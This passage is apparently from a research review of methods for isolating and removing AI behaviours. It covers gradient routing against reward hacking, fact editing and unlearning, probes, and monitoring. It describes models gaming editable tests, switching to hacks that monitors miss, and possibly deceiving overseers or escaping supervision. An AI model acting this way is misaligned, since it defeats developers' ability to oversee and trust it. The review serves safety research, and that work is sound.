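Ward and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters, which separated the behaviours less well. Two LoRA adapters on the same layer add to the same weight matrix, so an unflagged attempt tends to push them in similar directions. Adapters made of separate neurons have their own incoming and outgoing weights, so they can learn different things more easily.

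### Keeping the verdict out of the reward

With GRAFT, a hack earns the same reward whether or not the monitor catches it, so the model gains nothing by switching to hacks that the monitor misses. Leaving out the penalty was not enough to achieve this.

Ward and colleagues trained with a common algorithm, GRPO, which makes several attempts at each problem and compares their rewards $r$. They modified the comparison as follows:

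$$\hat a=\frac{r-\text{average reward of the unflagged attempts}}{\text{standard deviation of all the rewards}}$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if $\hat a$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that out of four attempts, two are flagged hacks with a reward of 1, one is an honest success with a reward of 1, and one is an honest failure with a reward of 0. The average over all four is 0.75, so the success is 0.25 above it and the failure 0.75 below. Since only these two attempts update the retain adapter, it would mostly learn what to avoid. If the baseline is instead the average of the unflagged attempts, which is 0.5, the success is 0.5 above and the failure 0.5 below. The two hacks are also 0.5 above, so training reinforces them as strongly as the honest success.

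The double strength in the table has a similar purpose. A flagged attempt changes only one of two equally large adapters, so at normal strength it would have about half the usual effect on the model's behaviour. Detected hacks would then spread more slowly than undetected ones, and the monitor's verdict would act as a mild penalty. The optimizer normally rescales updates to a standard size, which would cancel the doubling, so Ward and colleagues also changed how it estimates that size.

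### Arithmetic puzzles with an editable test

The main experiment used an environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model must combine a list of numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returns its answer together with the test that checks it, and earns the proxy reward if the answer passes that test. It can therefore weaken the test or alter the problem instead of solving it. A separate check, never used in training, shows whether the model solved the original problem.

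When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on these puzzles, only two learned to hack. Several others did so after fine-tuning on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained hacks. Ward and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-8B the same fine-tuning so that hacking would emerge consistently. Their monitor was a rule that always caught one kind of hack and never caught the other kinds.

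| Method | Attempts that hacked | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (after the fine-tuning) | 4.7% | – |
| Reward penalty | about 26% | 3 |
| GRAFT without routing | about 22% | 3 |
| GRAFT | 1.6% | 8 |
| GRAFT without the anchor task | 0.4% | 3 |

The penalty eliminated the kind of hack that the monitor could detect, but the model learned another kind instead. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. In the version without routing, every attempt updated both adapters, and the researchers still deleted one at the end. That version's 22% result shows that deleting half of the new neurons isn't enough if the monitor hasn't sorted the attempts.

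Before deletion, the GRAFT model used the detectable hack on up to 38% of attempts. After deletion, it hacked less than the base model and solved more puzzles in a version without loopholes. Ward and colleagues report an improvement of about 16 percentage points, but the figures in their appendix table, 79.2% for GRAFT and 60.2% for the base model, differ by 19 points.

The method that came closest to GRAFT was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model to hack during training and removes the instruction afterwards. The idea is that the model has less to learn about hacking if the prompt already calls for it. In the main experiment, inoculation prompting left some hacking in place and solved fewer puzzles than GRAFT. In a variant where only half of the puzzles had a loophole, it matched GRAFT on both measures. It might have done better in the main experiment too, because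 Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate for GRAFT and for the penalty but not for inoculation prompting. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the technique to train Claude models, and that it gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

GRAFT may have succeeded on the puzzles more by preventing undetected hacks from appearing than by routing them to the forget adapter. Even with both adapters running, the undetectable hacks did not emerge during training. The detectable hack already earned full reward, so the model had little to gain from any other. The experiment therefore can't show whether the forget adapter would have captured undetected hacks if they had been common.

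### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They trained a model with 135 million parameters in six simple environments, three times in each. In one environment, the model answered questions about everyday objects, and on some questions it got a small bonus for using any of four emphatic words. The monitor recognized only three of the words. When flagged answers were penalized, the model learned to use the fourth. Filtering out the flagged attempts also left high rates of undetectable hacking across the six environments.

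In some environments, the model trained with GRAFT kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter suppressed those hacks too. In all six environments, the final model hacked less than with any other method and did better than the base model at the intended task, though often not as well as a model trained with a penalty.

It isn't clear why the undetected hacks ended up in the forget adapter. This adapter may have already made them likely, leaving the retain adapter little to learn from them. Absorption is another possible explanation, but in exploratory experiments Ward and colleagues did not find the clear separation in gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

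The anchor task mattered much more here than in the puzzles. Without it, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two environments and below the base model's in a third. The researchers had trouble designing separate anchor tasks for such a small model, so they reused the same environments with only the retain adapter running and penalized flagged attempts. These anchor attempts made up a fifth of all attempts, so the verdict did affect the reward some of the time in this experiment.

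Three further tests show where the method breaks down:

- In an arithmetic environment, Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks. The final model then hacked about 60% of the time.
- In a sorting environment where the model tried to hack on every prompt, it produced no honest attempts for training to reinforce. GRAFT could not improve its sorting, while a penalty helped slightly.
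- When the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could recognize, GRAFT often still reduced hacking substantially. It hacked less than the penalty at every detection rate, but was often worse at the intended task.

The first result is the most worrying for a developer. GRAFT works only if the detected hacks resemble the undetected ones closely enough for the forget adapter to cover both, and nobody can check this for hacks they don't know about.

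### Recorded attempts and a larger model

Ward and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3-32B, but fine-tuned it on recordings of leading models attempting programming tasks instead of using reinforcement learning. Half of the recordings contained hacks. They labelled a fifth of those and left all other recordings unflagged, so about 44% of the unflagged recordings also contained hacks.

They tested the result on 99 new tasks with flawed grading, once with a prompt that told the model to look for shortcuts. GRAFT's model never hacked, compared with roughly 30% for the untrained model and for one trained only on honest recordings. It solved about as many tasks correctly as the latter. Without routing, the figure was about 80%. (Ward and colleagues note that ignoring an explicit instruction may not be desirable in itself. The prompt was a way to bring out the habit.)

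Without that prompt, most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. The researchers trained one model per method, and even zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. They chose the labelled hacks at random, so this experiment does not test a monitor that consistently misses certain kinds of hack.

The methods that GRAFT outperformed include its closest relative, inoculation adapters (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Inoculation Adapters*). This method first trains an adapter on examples of the bad trait alone. That adapter is then frozen and attached while a second adapter learns the task, and discarded afterward. GRAFT trains both adapters together, so its forget adapter can learn new hacks as they emerge during training. In nine fine-tuning experiments in *Inoculation Adapters*, inoculation adapters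 had on average the best observed trade-offs between suppressing the bad trait and keeping the good one, but the margins of error were too wide to say by how much.

### Choosing between a penalty and routing

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments where a penalty would backfire, and they did not measure how often penalties backfire in practice. Where a monitor has few systematic gaps, a penalty may be the better choice, because it also steers the model towards honest attempts. A developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing. All the reinforcement learning experiments used simple rules as monitors and tasks that end after a single answer. Routing might work differently with a language model as the monitor, or on tasks that take an agent hundreds of steps.

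An anchor task without loopholes may be hard to find for such agents. The puzzle results suggest one isn't always needed, but Ward and colleagues suspect it would become critical in longer training.

Another approach avoids the anchor task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalizes changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt, but not changes in its answers. This kept hacking below 3% in three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. Ward and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

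### Studying the forget adapter

Unlike most methods for removing a behaviour, GRAFT lets researchers examine the behaviour afterwards. They can attach an adapter that produces it and use the same model without the adapter as a control.

Ward and colleagues tested the puzzle-trained model on two other sets of programming problems with editable tests. On one set, it hacked on 39.6% of attempts with the forget adapter and 9.9% without it, compared with 11.5% for the base model. Its most common shortcut there was one the puzzles did not allow, so the adapter had learned something broader than a single trick. On the other set, the rates were 8.7% with the adapter and 1.2% without. But results varied widely between training runs, and in four of five versions with less familiar prompts, attaching the adapter barely changed the hacking rate.

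Researchers will probably learn more from running the adapter than from reading its weights. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of what fine-tuning had changed in a small model. The language model identified none of the 48 LoRA adapters with a hidden malicious behaviour from their weights, but it identified 41 when given a comparison of the small model's outputs with and without the adapter.

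Researchers could also train a model to describe the adapter. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, using thousands of fine-tuned models whose hidden topics they knew. The trained describer could name the hidden topics of new models with high accuracy, but a describer trained to name topics was essentially useless for summarizing news that a model had learned. Describing reward hacks would probably require a large collection of forget adapters with known contents.

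A forget adapter also learns more than reward hacking, because unflagged honest attempts train it too. Deleting it in those four versions with less familiar prompts lowered performance on the problems by 3 to 7 percentage points. A researcher who found unusual activity in the adapter would have to check whether it reflected hacking or ordinary programming skill.

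## Does knowing where a function sits help to monitor or edit it?

A developer who uses GRAFT knows which adapter should contain reward hacking, but activity in that adapter can also reflect ordinary programming skill. Knowing where a function sits helps an overseer only if monitoring that location detects problems better than monitoring the whole layer, or if changing it gives a cleaner edit than changing something else. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to edit facts in ordinary language models, where a fact's apparent location has usually been a poor guide to the best place to edit. Knowing exactly which weights learned the fact seems to help more, at least for erasing it.

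### Three meanings of "located"

People say that a function is located somewhere when they can read it there, when disturbing the place changes the model's behaviour, or when the place is a good one to edit. These criteria can point to different places, even in a tiny network. Suppose unit A registers the temperature and passes it to units B and C, and the output adds a constant to B's value and ignores C. An observer could read the temperature from any of the three units. Switching off A or B would ruin the answer, but switching off C would not affect it. To make every answer five degrees higher, an editor should change the constant, which carries no information about the temperature.

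A cluster of face-selective units is evidence that researchers can decode information about faces from its activity. Ablation and activation patching test whether the cluster affects behaviour. To show that the cluster is a good place to edit, researchers have to make the same kind of edit elsewhere and compare the results.

### Editing facts in ordinary models

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made that comparison for 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the building's name lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. If restoring some layers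 raised the probability to 0.462, it would recover half of the loss, which would suggest that those layers carry much of the fact.

Next they overwrote each fact with a false one using ROME, a method that makes a small, calculated change to one feed-forward weight matrix. They tried this at nine layers. If tracing had found the right place to edit, ROME should have worked best where the tracing effect was strongest. But the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

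Those percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the effect of layer probably comes from that one layer. Still, the experiment shows that ROME can overwrite a fact by editing a layer where tracing finds little sign of it. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. Tracing did predict success on that task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

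Later results are mixed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best layer for editing. If so, an editor has little use for a separate map of each fact. *SCAN* (2026) describes an editor that looks for components smaller than layers. After 1,000 successive edits, it beat the comparison methods on almost every measure. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), using causal tracing to choose which layers to edit scored less than half a point higher on three basic measures than always editing the last three layers. It scored four points higher on a finer test of generalization and two points lower on a finer test of whether other knowledge stayed intact.

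An edit can also succeed without replacing the original knowledge. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example in which ROME changes Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. In the unedited model, South Africa first appears among the likely next words at layer 39. After the edit, Germany is the top candidate at layer 24. The edited model gives the intended answer but reaches it differently, so a monitor built to watch normal recall might not detect the edited fact.

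Nearly all of this work concerns single facts, which researchers favor because they are easy to test (*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, 2026). Other kinds of learning may follow different patterns.

### Editing truthfulness at random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a broader behaviour, truthfulness, in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They used questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier study, they picked the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of those heads made the model more truthful. The same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, so truthfulness seemed to be located in the chosen heads.

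The difference disappeared in a stronger test, where Wang and Veitch replaced the fixed vector with the best edit that training could find for a given set of heads. Editing the chosen heads then worked about as well as an edit that could use every head in the model, but editing a random set of 16 heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these were each as effective, and none of the five distinguished true from false answers especially well.

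Suppressing the face region of Topo-Omni, a topographic model, stopped it from identifying faces, which shows that the region can control this behaviour. It doesn't show that the region is the only or best place to control it. To show that, researchers would have to search for the strongest edit at other places on the sheet.

### When the developer chose the weights

Causal tracing only estimates where a fact is, so the poor results might come from bad estimates. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) removed that doubt by choosing in advance which weights would learn which facts. They used data-dependent gradient masks like those of Cloud, Shilov and colleagues. The facts were personal details of 1,200 fictional people in six groups. Text about each group could update only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text updated all of them. The models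 had 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The researchers then tried to make the models forget three of the groups and remember the other three. They compared three existing methods with an "oracle" that was given the right weights and changed only those. The oracle simply trained the models to do worse on the details they should forget and better on those they should keep.

Boglioni and colleagues scored each method's precision as the chance that a random weight from the right set showed stronger signs of the edit than a random weight from outside it. Editing weights at random would score 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515 and the oracle 0.915. SimNPO nevertheless made the model forget almost as thoroughly as the oracle did, so an overseer who looked only at the model's answers would hardly have noticed that it had missed the right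 weights.

The methods differed more after further training. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the details of other fictional people, then asked it 200 times for each forgotten address. The oracle's models leaked the fewest addresses, but SimNPO did equally well on phone and driver's licence numbers. The oracle also differed from the other methods in procedure as well as location, so a fairer control would apply its simple procedure to an equally large random set of weights.

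The weights assigned to each group were scattered throughout the network. Any advantage the oracle had came from a list of weights, which didn't require related weights to be near each other.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, got a less encouraging result with known locations. They inserted synthetic facts into a 7-billion-parameter model, either through its own weights or through a LoRA adapter. A scoring method identified almost perfectly which route had been used (0.981 on the same kind of scale). The researchers then tried to erase 36 facts by each route. Erasing through LoRA worked better for 35 of them, so the route used to insert a fact was the better one for erasing it in only 17 cases, about what chance would predict.

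The best weights to change also depend on the erasing method. When Qian and colleagues selected weights separately for two closely related methods, the overlap was about 0.14, equivalent to two lists of 1,000 weights sharing about 250. In another of their comparisons, choosing weights at random gave better results than seven of nine more elaborate selection rules, several of which relied on estimates of where the knowledge was.

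These findings are compatible. Restricting an edit to the weights that learned something can protect the rest of the model, even if a different edit changes the behaviour more efficiently. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also questions whether confining changes to the right parameters in itself indicates effective removal. But location can matter a good deal when the aim is to remove the knowledge and not just the answer. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located weight vectors that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. Ablating the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made the model harder to attack.

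Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, suggest editing the stage where a model looks up a fact rather than the later stage where it extracts the answer from what it found. They expected these edits to last longer, because an edit to the later stage can leave the knowledge in the model's internal activity, where an attacker could still extract it another way.

GRAM's modules come closest to what an overseer would want here, because the developer can remove a subject by deleting the module that learned it, without having to choose where to edit. Editing within a module, for example to correct one fact about a virus, would bring back all of these difficulties.

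### Circuits are either consistent or specific

To map an ordinary model, an overseer would also have to decide how large the mapped parts should be. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two sizes of part in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they picked the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They defined the task's circuit as the parts picked for at least half of the examples.

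Consistency was the share of an example's parts that also belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, the study ablated the task's own circuit and, separately, the circuits of the other five tasks, then compared how much accuracy fell on that task. If ablating its own circuit lowered accuracy by 60 points and ablating the others lowered it by 40 on average, the gap would be 20 points.

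| Parts | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

A circuit made of large parts is stable, but removing it harms its own task no more than removing a circuit for something else. Removing a circuit made of neurons harms its own task far more, but that circuit includes hardly any of the neurons that matter for a given example. In the one model Li and Subramani tested, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons. These results fit Han and colleagues' finding of a small core of dedicated neurons and a much larger set that many tasks share.

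The circuits found also depended on the measurement method. Li and Subramani estimated effects with two methods, and the two resulting circuits of large components for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average. With one of those methods, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. An inspector could therefore mistake an artifact of the method for a property of the model.

Further ordinary training doesn't seem to help. In one model with public checkpoints, consistency peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined. A structured network would be an improvement if it had parts that were both consistent and specific, and Li and Subramani's two scores would be a good way to check this.

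### Alarms that need no map

For monitoring, a mapped region has to compete with tools that work on ordinary models. The cheapest is a probe, which in its simplest form calculates

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the layer's activity, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples, and $p$ is the estimated probability that, for example, a conversation is about weapons. An alarm that reads a single region uses the same formula with $w$ set to zero everywhere else. A probe on the full layer could learn those zeros if they worked best, and it can also use directions that span many units. With plenty of labelled examples that resemble future cases, a map therefore adds nothing that the probe couldn't learn from the examples.

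A map could help when labels are scarce. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units and the developer has 1,000 labelled examples. A probe on the whole layer can nearly always fit those examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so it may pick up on accidental patterns such as prompt length. A probe restricted to 64 units has almost no chance of fitting random labels, so a good fit is stronger evidence of a real pattern. But developers can also reduce overfitting in a whole-layer probe by penalizing large weights, and the 64-unit probe would have to outperform a probe trained that way.

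A probe, like the label on a mapped region, can reflect information that the model hardly uses. Researchers often pair probes with tests such as ablation for this reason, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing parts of language models.

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels for training. They turn a layer's activity $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $a$ and then rebuild an approximation $\hat x$ from it. Training minimizes

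$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second keeps most of the features at or near zero. Each feature is a direction in the layer, so the positions of the units don't matter. An inspector can browse the list of features without a category in mind, as with a topographic map. The list requires no change to the model, but it doesn't guarantee that each subject has one entry. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used about 600 features related to medicine from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B to label medical text.

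That project also shows how sparse autoencoders and probes can work together. One language model described each autoencoder feature in words, and another picked out the medical descriptions. The researchers used the matching features to label a sample of text, then trained a probe on a much smaller model to label text at scale. They chose a probe partly because running the autoencoder on everything would have taken too much compute, and partly because earlier studies had found sparse autoencoders worse than simple probes at classification.

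The TopoLM, Topo-Omni, GRAM and GRAFT papers do not compare an alarm on their own models with a probe on an ordinary one, so the case for structure as an aid to monitoring rests on arguments like the one about scarce labels. To prove it, researchers would need to compare the alarm with a probe on an ordinary model and with a probe on the whole layer of the structured model. The second comparison is needed because structured training might make information easier to read everywhere, in which case an advantage over the ordinary model would not come from the region itself.

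Even perfect detection of a subject in a model's activations may reveal little about the model's ability in that subject. The filtering experiments produced models that had learned almost no medicine, yet probes on their activations could tell medical from non-medical words nearly as well as probes on ordinary models. The models could recognize medical words without understanding them. Similarly, high activity in a "virology region" might mean only that the user had mentioned viruses.

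### Virology and deception

Virology is well suited to separation. Readers can usually tell whether a text is about virology, so developers can label examples, and GRAM and REX both depend on such labels. Much of the knowledge is also of little use outside virology.

Deception is much harder to label. Suppose a model reports that a backup has finished when it hasn't. The report reads the same whether the model made a mistake or detected the failure and hid it, so labelling it correctly would require knowing the model's internal state, which is what the overseer was hoping to learn. Labelling texts about deception, such as novels, court reports and advice about scams, wouldn't solve this, because it would train the labelled part to represent the concept of deception, which an honest model also needs.

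Long-range planning poses a different problem. A plan to move a company's database and a plan to escape supervision both involve setting intermediate goals, anticipating obstacles and tracking progress. An overseer would want to remove the aim of escaping and keep the planning skill, but the aim may not have its own parts of the network. Wang and Veitch's experiment on truthfulness hints at this, since so many different heads could control the behaviour. The analogy is loose, because their questions tested whether the model repeats popular errors, which it can do without intending to deceive.

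There is still a reasonable case that some dangerous functions are separable. GRAM's removal became more effective in larger models, relative to an ordinary model of the same size. GRAFT shows that a developer can isolate a behaviour, not just a subject, if a monitor recognizes enough examples. Deceiving an overseer may also require specialized knowledge that people can label, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning or set traps to test it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests leaving such material out of the training data but does not test this. A capable model might still work some of it out, and a model trained without it would be less useful to safety researchers.

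The strongest case against separability is that skills may not have components of their own. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) reports that networks spread the features for a skill across many components, which makes it hard to move that skill into a smaller network. The paper also raises the possibility that intelligence is best understood as a single algorithm. If so, it might be impossible to build a narrow system that is as good at its job as a general one, and equally hard to remove one general ability from a model without weakening the others. The experiments used a simple pruning method, and a better one might separate skills more fully. But the shared circuits in Li and Subramani's models also suggest that skills are hard to separate. In one model, all six tasks relied on the same 17 large parts, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks.

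Specialized knowledge seems separable enough to be worth isolating, but general reasoning probably isn't. Tendencies such as reward hacking fall in between, and how well they can be isolated depends largely on whether people can recognize examples of them.

### Filtering single words instead

A developer who only wants a model not to know a labelled subject may not need to confine that subject to a particular part of the network. Token-level filtering can instead remove it from the training data word by word. If a news story about a drought mentions a disease in one sentence, document-level filtering must keep or discard the whole story, while token-level filtering can drop the medical words and keep the rest.

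The researchers tried two versions of token filtering, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In one, the model reads the medical words but never learns to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces the words, so the model never sees them. In the largest models (1.8 billion parameters), the placeholder version slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, as mentioned earlier, while filtering whole documents slowed it about 30-fold. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

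Filtering was also harder to undo than unlearning. An attacker who fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text needed about 13 times as many tokens to restore the placeholder model as one treated with RMU. The filtered model was also easier to control. After training to refuse medical questions, it refused them about twice as often as an ordinary model did, without refusing noticeably more other questions. This is probably because it could tell words it had learned from words it hadn't, which also means that it was bad at distinguishing one medical field from another.

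Filtering needs no special architecture, and labelling the data took a small fraction of the computation used for training. Its main weakness is sensitivity to labelling errors. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, whereas gradient routing can absorb some of what the labels miss. A stricter filter partly compensates, but it removes more harmless text, so the model must be larger to do equally well on everything else.

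Filtering a subject out of the training data leaves no module that an overseer can switch on for trusted users. A developer could instead train a second copy of the model on the missing subject. The researchers expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. For one or two subjects, keeping two copies may be simpler than using GRAM. Removable modules make more sense when there are many combinations of subjects to offer, or when many labels are missing. Neither approach helps much with a tendency that nobody can label.

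### How a tidy map could mislead

A clear map can lead overseers to neglect the rest of the network. If a region labelled "deception" stays inactive, they may conclude that the model is honest, even though other units could be producing deceptive behaviour. Wang and Veitch conclude from their own experiment that knowing which heads encode truthfulness doesn't provide a way to monitor it, because a change at an unrelated location can alter the behaviour. There is also a risk that a network satisfies its spatial loss without forming a useful map.

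A map of where a model's functions sit can also go out of date. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating by Old Maps* that a mechanism found in a model's current weights is an unreliable guide to later updates, because training keeps changing the weights. Qian and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem within individual unlearning runs. Revising their choice of weights partway through improved the result in six of twelve runs, though the average gain was small.

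Checking that the region responds to the right inputs would reveal none of this, and neither would one successful ablation. For a more demanding check, the developer could copy the model, hold the marked region's activity at its normal level, and train the rest of the copy to perform the function. If the copy needed about as much training as a model that had never had the function, the region would be hard to replace. If it needed only a few examples, the rest of the network already held most of what the function requires, and a quiet region would be weak evidence that the function was inactive.

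The alarm needs a similar test with deliberately planted functions. One team could use masks like those in *LACUNA* to train a harmless but recognizable behaviour into weights outside the marked region. A second team, not told where the behaviour was, would try to detect it with both an alarm on the region and a probe on the whole layer. If the probe caught it and the alarm missed it, relying on the map would have made monitoring worse.
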